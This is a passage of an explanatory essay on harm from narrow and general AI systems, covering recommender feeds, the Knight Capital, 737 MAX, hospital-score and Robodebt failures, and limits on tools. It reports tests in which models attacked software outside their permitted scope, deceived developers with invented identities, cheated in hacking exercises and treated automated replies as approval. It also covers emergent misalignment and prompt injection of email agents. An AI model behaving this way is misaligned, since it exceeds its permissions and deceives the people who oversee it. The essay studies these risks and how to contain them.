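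The argument works only if the algorithm can benefit from delayed effects, a feed can change users' preferences, and the extreme users are the predictable ones. Each condition is plausible, but Russell writes as if all of this is already happening, and the argument alone can't establish that.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah finds several widely read arguments for worrying about recommender systems unconvincing. He accepts that the systems operate at a huge scale, but he thinks an untested theory of this kind, applied to billions of different people, is barely better than guessing. He also points out that many of the supposed problems are older than recommender systems. He finds another explanation more compelling, in which people now see the other side's worst behaviour picked from hundreds of millions of people, rather than from thousands as before. That would happen even if no algorithm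 changed anybody's preferences.

Other sceptics doubt that current algorithms are good enough to change users' tastes. Doing so is hard, and any gain would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. A user who discovers a new channel and then watches all of it may have learned only that the channel exists, without any change in what they want.

The main evidence in Russell's favour comes from simulations. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a toy news service with several types of user and article. Whenever the recommender put an article first, the type of user who was shown it became more interested in its topic. Users who disliked the top article became less likely to come back. The researchers wrote both effects into the simulation, so some change in the users was inevitable.

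The experiment tested whether the training method affected how much users changed. In the ordinary version, each recommender learned to predict the next click. In the other, 20 recommenders trained in parallel, and at regular intervals the software replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. The objective was accuracy in both versions. With the copying, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed sooner. The audience typically ended up being almost entirely one type of user.

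Copying rewards delayed effects. A recommender that has made its users more uniform finds them easier to predict, so it scores well and gets copied, even though no single recommender plans ahead. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%, which fits the sceptics' point that weak algorithms can't cause it. The researchers also moved recommenders between groups of users to keep each one from benefiting from its own past influence. This worked in two simpler tests but failed in the news service.

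Real platforms do something a little like the copying step. Their engineers try a new ranking on a random group of users and keep it if those users engage more. A ranking that made its test group easier to please would have an advantage, although most tests are probably too short for that to matter much.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. The simulated users' preferences could shift, and their choices were more predictable under some preferences than others. The researchers measured how engaging users found the recommended items at the time, then scored the same items by the users' starting preferences and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

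| Recommender | Engagement at the time | By starting preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by what users wanted at the start. The short-term recommender pulled users in the same direction, though much less strongly. Adding a penalty fixed most of the problem but reduced engagement somewhat.

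Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice. Platforms including YouTube have used reinforcement learning in their recommenders, so the long-term version isn't purely hypothetical. Still, although a recommender could behave as Russell describes under plausible conditions, there is no direct evidence that this explains much of what has happened to politics.

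### Anger on Twitter

There is much better evidence that rankings select hostile posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then mixed the two sets and asked questions about every tweet.

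The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the ratings typically varied). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents after reading them.

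The researchers also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it, because people who follow angry accounts might simply want angry tweets. Participants very slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they preferred the chronological ones for political tweets. The algorithm apparently gave people political content that they would react to but wouldn't have chosen, a fairly clear case of a proxy objective diverging from the goal it stands in for.

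When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by what users said they wanted instead of by the proxy, anger and hostility fell. But hostility fell almost entirely because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

The study covered one point in time and measured how people felt right after reading, so it can't show whether the feeling lasts. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

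### What happens when the feed changes

The largest experiments ran during the 2020 American election. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a chronological feed and kept the usual ranking for others. The participants were 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023).

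The chronological feed increased the political content and content from untrustworthy sources that people saw on both platforms, and decreased the uncivil content they saw on Facebook. Over three months, however, it had no significant effect on affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party) or on people's views about political issues.

That is good evidence against a large, quick effect on individual users, but a small one could still matter. The experiments could detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 a year, so an effect too small for the experiments to detect could equal a year of the national trend.

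A chronological feed also changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only users' exposure to certain political posts. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer before the 2024 election. A language model identified political posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others. The control groups saw their normal feeds.

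Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each change to about three years of the national trend. Anger ratings collected inside the feed moved by about 5 points out of 100 in the expected directions, but the effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey.

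Both main intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. The researchers also didn't follow participants long enough to find out whether the warmer feelings lasted. But opposite changes to the feed produced opposite results of similar size, and about three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience. I take this as decent evidence that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents, at least briefly.

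None of these experiments tests Russell's claim, because feeling colder towards a party isn't the same as becoming easier to predict. They also leave out the effect on creators. A participant with a chronological or gentler feed still reads posts by people who learned what to write from the normal ranking. A 2023 review, *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, describes a loop in which people seeking attention repeat whatever the algorithm rewards. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered users can't measure that loop.

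The missing effect could be large, but there are reasons to doubt that feeds explain most of American polarization. Polarization was rising for decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest in the groups least likely to use the internet, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent increase.

### Myanmar and the death of a teenager

What happened in Myanmar was far worse than political coldness. From August 2017, a military campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mainly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most users treated it as the whole internet. The mission also called for an independent investigation into how far posts had led to violence. In 2022 Amnesty International concluded that Facebook's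 algorithms had amplified the hatred and contributed substantially to the atrocities.

The mission's finding is about how people used the platform, and few would now dispute it. Amnesty's conclusion about the algorithms is harder to prove, because nobody can compare Myanmar with a Myanmar where Facebook showed posts in chronological order. People have also blamed mob killings on WhatsApp, which has no engagement-ranked feed, so hateful messages can spread without one. The 2018 weights can't have caused the expulsions, which began months earlier, although Facebook was already ranking posts by engagement at the time.

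A British coroner made a more direct finding in the case of Molly Russell, who died from an act of self-harm in 2017, when she was 14. He concluded in 2022 that material she had seen on social media had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", and that algorithms had supplied some of it without her asking. Coroners don't decide legal liability, and one death can't show how common such harm is. But this is an official finding that a system that can only rank content played a part in a child's death, which is a far worse outcome than a lost game.

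### Which limit failed?

These cases show that a system with a narrow output can do more than a little harm. The software only produced lists, which are about as narrow as outputs get. It also didn't need a sophisticated understanding of politics or teenagers to do this harm, since it was mostly making poor predictions about what each person would click on.

The recommender system had scale instead. If its rankings contributed to serious harm for one user in 10,000, that would be 300,000 people on a platform with three billion users. Nobody would notice the same rate of harm among the far smaller number of people who play against a chess engine.

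The harm bound survives because it always depended on a system's environment as well as its output. Recommender systems limited the output but not the environment. A feed had billions of readers, some of them armed, so the worst outcome it could reach was always terrible, and the output limit turned out to give little protection by itself.

Anyone can judge whether a system's environment is open before it is deployed, by asking who will receive its output and what they might do with it. If openness were visible only afterwards, a critic could fairly say that the argument is too convenient, since its defenders could answer any example of a harmful narrow system by declaring its environment open. The output of Shannon's machine reached only a board and one opponent, while Facebook knew that its ranking reached billions of people. The argument does, however, cover fewer systems than the phrase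 "narrow AI" suggests. Many commercial systems are useful because people act on their output, and this is also how some of the harm in trading and public administration arises.

A narrow system can cause many kinds of harm, but it causes them all by the same route. A feed affects the world only by influencing what people see. Those people can then do anything people can do, and the results include a political party's change of tone and a girl's death. Knowing the route still helps, because one change to the ranking can reduce several harms at once, and nobody has to check whether the feed is also doing harm by another route, such as the company's bank account.

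### Can the operators fix it?

Operators can also change or stop a recommender, which might be the most important difference from the general systems that worry Russell. Facebook's ranking software never interfered with changes to it. When the company cut the value of an "angry" reaction to zero in 2020, the software applied the new formula. Piccardi and colleagues were even able to rearrange a platform's feed without its cooperation.

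The obstacles were human. In April 2019, data scientists proposed limiting the spread of long reshare chains. Facebook made a related change for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that it reduced false content. When staff suggested going further, Zuckerberg said he was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it if it significantly reduced the interactions that the formula measured, according to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz. Engagement was the proxy objective, but it was also what the company sold to advertisers, so managers had a reason to protect it even after their own researchers had told them what was wrong with it.

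Wiener's bottle factory had a similar delay, but its owner learned about the mistake from his losses, whereas Facebook's mistake was good for business by most of the company's measures.

The fixes could also have unintended effects. When Facebook reduced the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020, it left comments with a far higher weight than anything else. Narayanan thinks this may have helped posts designed to start arguments, though he has no data from after the change. He argues that engineers have very little control over the effects of a system like this, because they can adjust only a handful of weights and billions of people respond to each adjustment. Facebook also trained a model to demote posts that users had called "bad for the world". It worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company used a weaker version.

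Switching the ranking off is easier than repairing it, but doesn't undo all its effects. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so its past recommendations continue to shape a chronological feed. Creators who have spent years learning to provoke comments may also take a while to unlearn the habit.

Operators first have to find out that something is wrong, and their usual method, comparing users who have a new ranking with users who don't, is poorly suited to this kind of harm. It works for measuring clicks, and fairly well for measuring whether people come back the next week. But if a ranking damages a country's politics, the damage affects users in both groups, so the comparison may show no difference.

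## What do accidents with other single-purpose systems show?

The political effects of feeds are hard to judge because nobody can observe how a country's politics would have gone without them. With some other single-purpose systems, investigators could trace the harm step by step. Four examples are Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012, the flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX, a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, and Australia's automated debt scheme, known as Robodebt.

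Only the hospital score involved machine learning, in the broad sense that its makers fitted a formula to past data. People wrote the rules for the other three by hand. All four are still a fair test of the claim about narrow systems, because the bound on harm depends on what a system's outputs can affect, however the software was made. They can't test the claims about competence, since none of these programs could search for loopholes.

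### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. The SEC published its findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

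In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of SMARS called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. The feature relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg without a working counter to stop it.

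In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned the 212 customer orders that went through the faulty code into 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up over half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other traders paid higher or lower prices than they otherwise would have.

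An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but they didn't generally read messages of that type. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers started running Power Peg as well.

Unlike the chess engine's owner, who had no written cap on bets, Knight had a written limit of $2 million on the account that collected the unwanted shares. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order, so Knight's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the limit.

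### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, lowered an aircraft's nose when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. To do this, it tilted the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. If the pilots corrected the tilt and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS tilted the tail again.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used the reading from only one. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), a single failed sensor set off MCAS in two crashes, and the pilots could not counteract it. The first crash killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018, and the second killed 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*. Regulators grounded the aircraft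 that month.

MCAS had a very narrow output, tilting one part of the tail, and it did what its designers intended for the reading it received. It was dangerous because it could repeatedly control something that everyone on board depended on, and because Boeing had assumed that pilots would be able to take over in time. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee's investigators criticised "faulty assumptions about pilot response times".

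Boeing's revised MCAS software compares both sensors and acts only once each time they show the nose too high. It also can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. MCAS still has the same task, but these changes greatly reduced its power to cause a crash.

### A score for patients and a formula for debts

The hospital score is the clearest case of a wrong proxy objective. Hospitals wanted to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker people cost more. In a 2019 *Science* study, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the scores of about 50,000 patients at one hospital.

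Obermeyer and colleagues found that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it gave Black patients scores that were too low for their health. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

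The remedy was fairly simple. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to make the score predict a mixture of health and cost, their measure of the bias fell by 84%. The score was still a single number for each patient.

Robodebt also relied on a bad proxy. Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often held only an annual figure. The scheme divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her average income is $1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme counts $1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was unemployed. If the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned over $100, the scheme calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight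 and bills her $5,850 for the half-year, although she owes nothing.

The averaging would have been harmless if staff had then checked the results against payslips, but the scheme largely left recipients to prove that a debt was wrong. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging before the scheme began. The commission also heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for money under the scheme.

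| | Knight's SMARS | MCAS | Hospital score | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning? | No | No | Yes, broadly | No |
| Output | Orders to trade shares | A tilt of the tail | One number per patient | A debt calculation and a letter |
| What it controlled | Knight's money, and briefly some share prices | Whether the nose went down | Who got extra care | Whom the state pursued for money |
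| How fast it acted | Over 1,000 trades a second | Seconds | Months | Weeks |
| People reached | One firm and others trading 154 stocks | 346 killed; many more flew on the aircraft | About 50,000 in the study; similar tools covered perhaps 200 million a year | About 433,000 |
| How long the fault ran | 45 minutes | Nearly two years in service, but minutes on each fatal flight | At least the three years studied | Over four years |
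| Could anyone undo the harm? | Very little of it | No | The scores, but not the missed care | The debts, but not the distress or deaths |

### What made the harm large?

When a fault does roughly the same damage each time, its total harm is simple arithmetic:

$$\text{total harm} \approx \text{harm per action} \times \text{actions per minute} \times \text{minutes until somebody stops it}.$$

Knight lost only about $115 per trade, but the total was disastrous because SMARS made about 89,000 trades a minute and staff took 45 minutes to stop it. Robodebt was far slower, but its harm also added up, because the average false debt was about A$4,100 and the government kept sending letters for years. MCAS was different because a single failure could kill everybody on board, so the pilots had to stop it within one flight.

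A narrow output mainly limits the harm per action, because it restricts the kinds of action available. How well this works depends on the domain. Unlike a chess program, MCAS controlled something important, the angle of an aircraft's nose. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* similarly argues that a malicious expert could use a model with only biological skills to develop a weapon.

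Restricting a program to one task doesn't slow it down, reduce the number of people it reaches, or help anyone notice a fault sooner. If anything, a narrow task can be easier to run at very high speed, because it needs no human judgement at each step.

Links to other systems fall somewhere in between. The hospital score could affect patients only through the doctors and administrators who relied on it. SMARS could affect other traders only by sending orders that moved share prices, but that single link was enough to cause harm because it led to a whole stock market.

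A narrow output also makes harm easier to limit, because designers can state a useful safeguard in one sentence. SMARS could have compared the orders it sent with the orders it received. MCAS could have checked the second sensor, and Robodebt could have required a payslip before anyone demanded money. These rules would have prevented most of the harm, and designers could have written them without listing every way the software might fail. Designers still have to add such rules, even when a narrow output makes them easy to write.

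### Harm and the power people hand over

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) write in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that, with current technology, the harm done by AI is "limited to power that we put directly in their control". The accidents mostly support this, but "directly" is too strong, because the hospital score, like a social media feed, did not directly control anything. The paper's framework allows for such cases by counting systems that inform human decisions as having some control over the world.

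The framework also offers a practical way to estimate the worst a system could do. An analyst imagines a malicious person taking over the AI component and asks how much damage they could cause. This test would have identified all four systems as dangerous in advance. For example, someone who controlled SMARS could have bankrupted Knight, and someone who controlled the original MCAS could have crashed an aircraft.

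People can disagree widely about how much harm a system's failure could cause. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of software that controls cooling at a nuclear plant. If the backup cooling works, the worst result of a failure is a lost day of production. If it doesn't, the plant could lose its core, and if the containment building also fails, a meltdown could harm millions of people. An analyst assessing the software therefore has to decide which of the surrounding safeguards to trust.

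The paper draws on normal accident theory, set out by the sociologist Charles Perrow in 1984. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part quickly affects others. Operators can't understand what is happening quickly enough, so their precautions may make things worse, as happened when Knight's engineers removed the working code. A rival account, high reliability theory, is based on the fact that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without major accidents, through constant training and careful procedures. The two theories are easier to reconcile when considered over time, because a good safety record can make people complacent and practice can slowly drift from the written rules.

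Knight fits the idea of drift quite well. It had left dead code on its servers for nine years, and in October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. The company fixed that fault but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. It's less clear that the accident was inevitable, since the SEC found that a second person checking the servers could have prevented it.

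Williams and Yampolskiy use four factors to judge whether people can step in: the delay before an output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how closely people watch it, and how easily they can correct it. Knight did badly on all four. Robodebt should have been far easier to stop, because letters take weeks to do harm, recipients complained publicly, and the government could have stopped sending them. It continued because officials and ministers defended it. A framework that measures whether operators can correct a fault may not account for whether they want to.

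These four cases don't show how often narrow systems cause serious harm. They are well known because they went badly, while minor failures, such as a spam filter losing an email, don't lead to inquiries. SMARS itself handled at least 1% of American share trading in the period before the accident. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found that fewer than a tenth involved malice, but that database also contains only failures. The cases can disprove the claim that a narrow task guarantees small harm, but not the weaker claim that most narrow systems are fairly safe, which may well be true.

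### Could many narrow systems cause a catastrophe together?

Each of these accidents involved one system. A larger worry is that people might hand so many decisions to software with measurable targets that nobody could steer the overall result. In the March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", which could cause "a slow-rolling catastrophe". A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime. A powerful system aiming to reduce reports might make people feel safe and discourage them from complaining, while crime stayed the same.

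Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, read this as an argument about narrow systems and found it unconvincing. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* also describes it as an argument about special-purpose AI. Ngo's main complaint was that such exceptional claims need exceptional evidence, and so far they rested on half a blog post and one follow-up investigation. He also argued that suppressing complaints or capturing a regulator would require planning over long periods against people trying to prevent it, which a system trained on a simple measure in one field couldn't do. He thought a system general enough to do it could probably also follow a vague instruction, such as "make the city safer", so its developers would have less need to give it a crude target.

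He also doubted that institutions would be forced into such a position. The largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, and governments already regulate finance and health care to prevent much smaller dangers. If millions of systems pursued different simple goals, their effects might mostly cancel out. Narrow AI would also bring benefits, such as better tools for research and for understanding the economy, which could help people keep control.

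Christiano replied that he had in mind systems that understand the world in detail and can plan, and that he hadn't meant to distinguish between narrow and general systems. He didn't think that Facebook's feed steers the future towards political polarisation in any meaningful sense, any more than a toaster steers the world towards toast. He thought that even if the feed does polarise people, the connection is accidental, and making the feed better at its job wouldn't reliably make it better at polarising them.

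Christiano said that his argument didn't depend on competition becoming fiercer. If AI helps most with goals that are easy to measure, the organisations that pursue those goals will do better than others and gradually control more of the world's resources. Ngo answered that organisations that pursue bad measures also suffer for it. A company that cares only about revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. Christiano thought this supported his argument, because long-term survival and profit are also fairly easy to measure.

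Ngo then asked why people couldn't keep improving AI and replace the faulty systems. Christiano answered partly that change might accelerate so much that they would run out of time. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he added that people would have made "some collective system much more powerful than humans", which could stop them from reversing the change. Carl Shulman, commenting on the original essay, doubted that a slow decline would last long. He expected that people with reasonably well-behaved AI would use it to fix such problems, and that people who could no longer do this would lose control almost completely. Christiano accepted that the slow stage might be brief, but thought it was people's last chance to act.

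By the end, Ngo and Christiano disagreed mostly about what a capable system learns from its training. Ngo expected a system trained on many different instructions to learn to follow instructions, and thought that years of outside study would expose most systems that hadn't. Christiano thought it might instead learn to do whatever its evaluators would rate highly. The two behaviors can look the same for a long time, so testing might not distinguish them. Christiano admitted that his essay had barely explored this question, and Ngo became more sympathetic to the argument once he understood that it wasn't about narrow systems.

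The exchange gives little support to the idea that many narrow systems could cause a catastrophe of this kind by themselves. Both men think it would take systems with a much broader understanding of the world, but they disagree about what goals such systems would have.

The accidents somewhat weaken the case for Ngo's confidence in regulation. An SEC rule had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders since July 2011, but Knight's compliance staff concluded that the company met it without having considered whether SMARS might malfunction. Once somebody decided to act, however, correcting these systems was an ordinary engineering or administrative job. Knight disconnected its router, regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and the Australian government stopped averaging incomes, all without resistance from the software.

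## Can limiting a general system's task and tools restore the limit on damage?

Engineers could make Knight's trading software and the 737 MAX's flight-control software safer with simple rules because each program did only one kind of thing. A general system has no such boundary, so its owner has to create one. For example, a small firm might connect its email to a large language model that can also discuss law, write programs and plan holidays, but want the model to handle only email.

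The owner could narrow the system by telling the model to stick to email, training it further on email alone, or withholding the means to do anything else. Only withholding the means shrinks the action space and can therefore lower the harm bound $B$. Instructions and training affect how likely the system is to use the actions it still has.

### Telling a system to stay on its task

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of how well instructions constrain AI models. AISI gave three OpenAI models simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the exercise. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's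 GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Unclear wording might explain part of this. But Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after AISI tightened the wording to permit attacks only on a list of local systems. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

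The 29.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, and Astra may have behaved differently when it noticed signs of a simulation. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that most scenarios also began partway through a task, with a summary of earlier work that AISI had written. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's launch announcement portrayed Astra as a far better-behaved model. That could be true of ordinary use, since AISI drew on earlier incidents to find situations where models misbehave, and most everyday tasks are probably less likely to lead to misbehavior. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across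 settings.

In July, AISI reported that every model in its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat, which it defined as taking any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. The rate was 12.6% of runs for Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

An instruction can also leave gaps, like any other list of prohibitions. In another AISI exercise, the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but OpenAI says nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use their internet access. Even a complete instruction leaves every forbidden target reachable, so $B$ does not change.

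### Training a system on one task

Extra training on one task can change behaviour far outside it. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model could still discuss any subject after this narrow training, and it gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. About a fifth of its replies to a chosen set of questions were of this kind.

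### Giving a system only what the job needs

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975) wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", a computer security rule called least privilege. Tool restriction applies this rule to AI by limiting which programs, accounts or devices a system may operate.

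The bound $B(T)$ is the harm in the worst outcome a system can reach with its set of tools $T$. Adding a tool, like adding any other action, can raise this bound but never lower it.

The owner should therefore choose the set of tools with the lowest $B(T)$ that is still enough for the job. Usually nobody can calculate this, but removing every tool the job doesn't need is a reasonable approximation.

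Suppose the firm's owner gives the email assistant its permissions one at a time.

| Permissions | What the owner gains | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages and answer the owner's questions | Summaries of a full inbox | The owner acts on a false summary, and pays a fraudulent invoice or misses a court deadline |
| Also write drafts | Replies ready to check | The owner sends a draft without reading it properly, and it commits the firm to a ruinous contract |
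| Also send messages | No need to check each reply | Private letters go to strangers, and staff pay out the firm's savings on instructions they think came from the owner |
| Also run code on the owner's computer | Help with almost anything | The firm loses its files and its online accounts, and the computer attacks other people's |

With the first two sets of permissions, the assistant can cause harm only through what the owner does. Permission to write drafts hardly changes what the assistant can affect, because it could already show the owner a reply to copy. But a draft makes a bad message easier to send, since the owner only has to press a button.

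An assistant with permission to send messages can do so without the owner's involvement. The owner could restore some of the lost protection by limiting that permission, for example to 20 messages a day and only to existing contacts. The assistant could still do serious damage with those messages, but it couldn't write to a newspaper or to ten thousand strangers.

Permission to run code is more dangerous in combination with other tools. Many websites let people reset a password by clicking a link in an email. An assistant that can both run code and read email can request a reset, open the link, and take over any account that relies on one. It couldn't do this with only one of those permissions. The bound on damage can be far higher for a set of tools than for any one of them, so the owner has to judge permissions together.

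These limits also help if someone else takes control of the assistant's objective. An email assistant reads messages from strangers, and some messages may contain instructions meant for it. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent can carry out malicious instructions only if it has tools to act on them. The blocked transfers in the simulated bank showed the same benefit when the model itself was at fault.

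### Why one general tool can undo a short list

The owner might take away the assistant's permission to send email but leave its permission to run code. This achieves very little if the computer stores the email password, because the assistant can use a few lines of code to log in to the mail server and send any message.

Stein gives a similar example in which ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a tool made for Google Drive, through a web browser with the user's login details, or by running code with the right access keys. Removing the Google Drive tool leaves the other two routes open.

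The limit on damage therefore depends little on how many tools the system has. Ten tools that only look up train times are safer than one command line. Some narrow tools are dangerous too, such as one that transfers cryptocurrency, but the owner can see what such a tool does and limit it. With a command line, the owner has to anticipate every program that anyone could write. Blocking the command that deletes files, for example, doesn't stop a script from overwriting them with blanks.

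An assistant that must run code needs a different kind of limit, which restricts the files, passwords and networks the code can reach. Such a limit comes close to a sandbox, an environment separated from other systems so that actions inside it have no effect outside.

For some jobs, no list of narrow tools would be enough. A programming assistant, for example, has to run code that nobody has written yet. Stein found that software development tools made up 90% of downloads among the agent tools in the study, so agents are most popular in the field where it is hardest to restrict them to a short list of tools.

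### Writing the domain down

The chess engine's limit could disappear unnoticed because nobody had written it down. Makers of self-driving cars write down their systems' limits as an operational design domain, which the engineering standards body SAE International defines as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. A driverless taxi's domain might include mapped streets in one city at up to 40 miles an hour, and exclude snow. If snow starts to fall, the taxi has to bring itself to a safe stop.

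Because the domain is written down, engineers can test the taxi on those streets and in that weather without having to show that it can drive in other conditions. If the company later wants to operate in snow, someone has to change the document, and a regulator can ask what new evidence supports the change.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) proposed that developers define an operational design domain for a general AI system, which is a concrete range of operation, and assess the risks within it. Khlaaf's reason is that nobody can assess the risks of a system that might do anything anywhere. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz similarly suggests that governments could require a specification for high-risk uses that states the domain, its boundary, the safety measures, and the abilities the system must not have.

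The idea is harder to apply to an office assistant than to a taxi. A taxi can measure its position and speed, and can usually tell whether it is snowing. No instrument detects when an assistant moves from routine bookkeeping to helping hide a debt. A second language model could judge this, but it could also make a mistake, like the classifier that labelled lava as a target because it had no label for lava.

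A system can also do harm without leaving its written domain. A driverless taxi can kill a pedestrian on one of its mapped streets. For an AI assistant, the useful parts of a written domain are the limits a computer can check, such as "only this folder", "only these recipients" or "no more than £200 a day". These limits are permissions, so for the most part a written domain for a general system protects people only as well as the permissions that enforce it do.

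### Would the restrictions hold against a very capable system?

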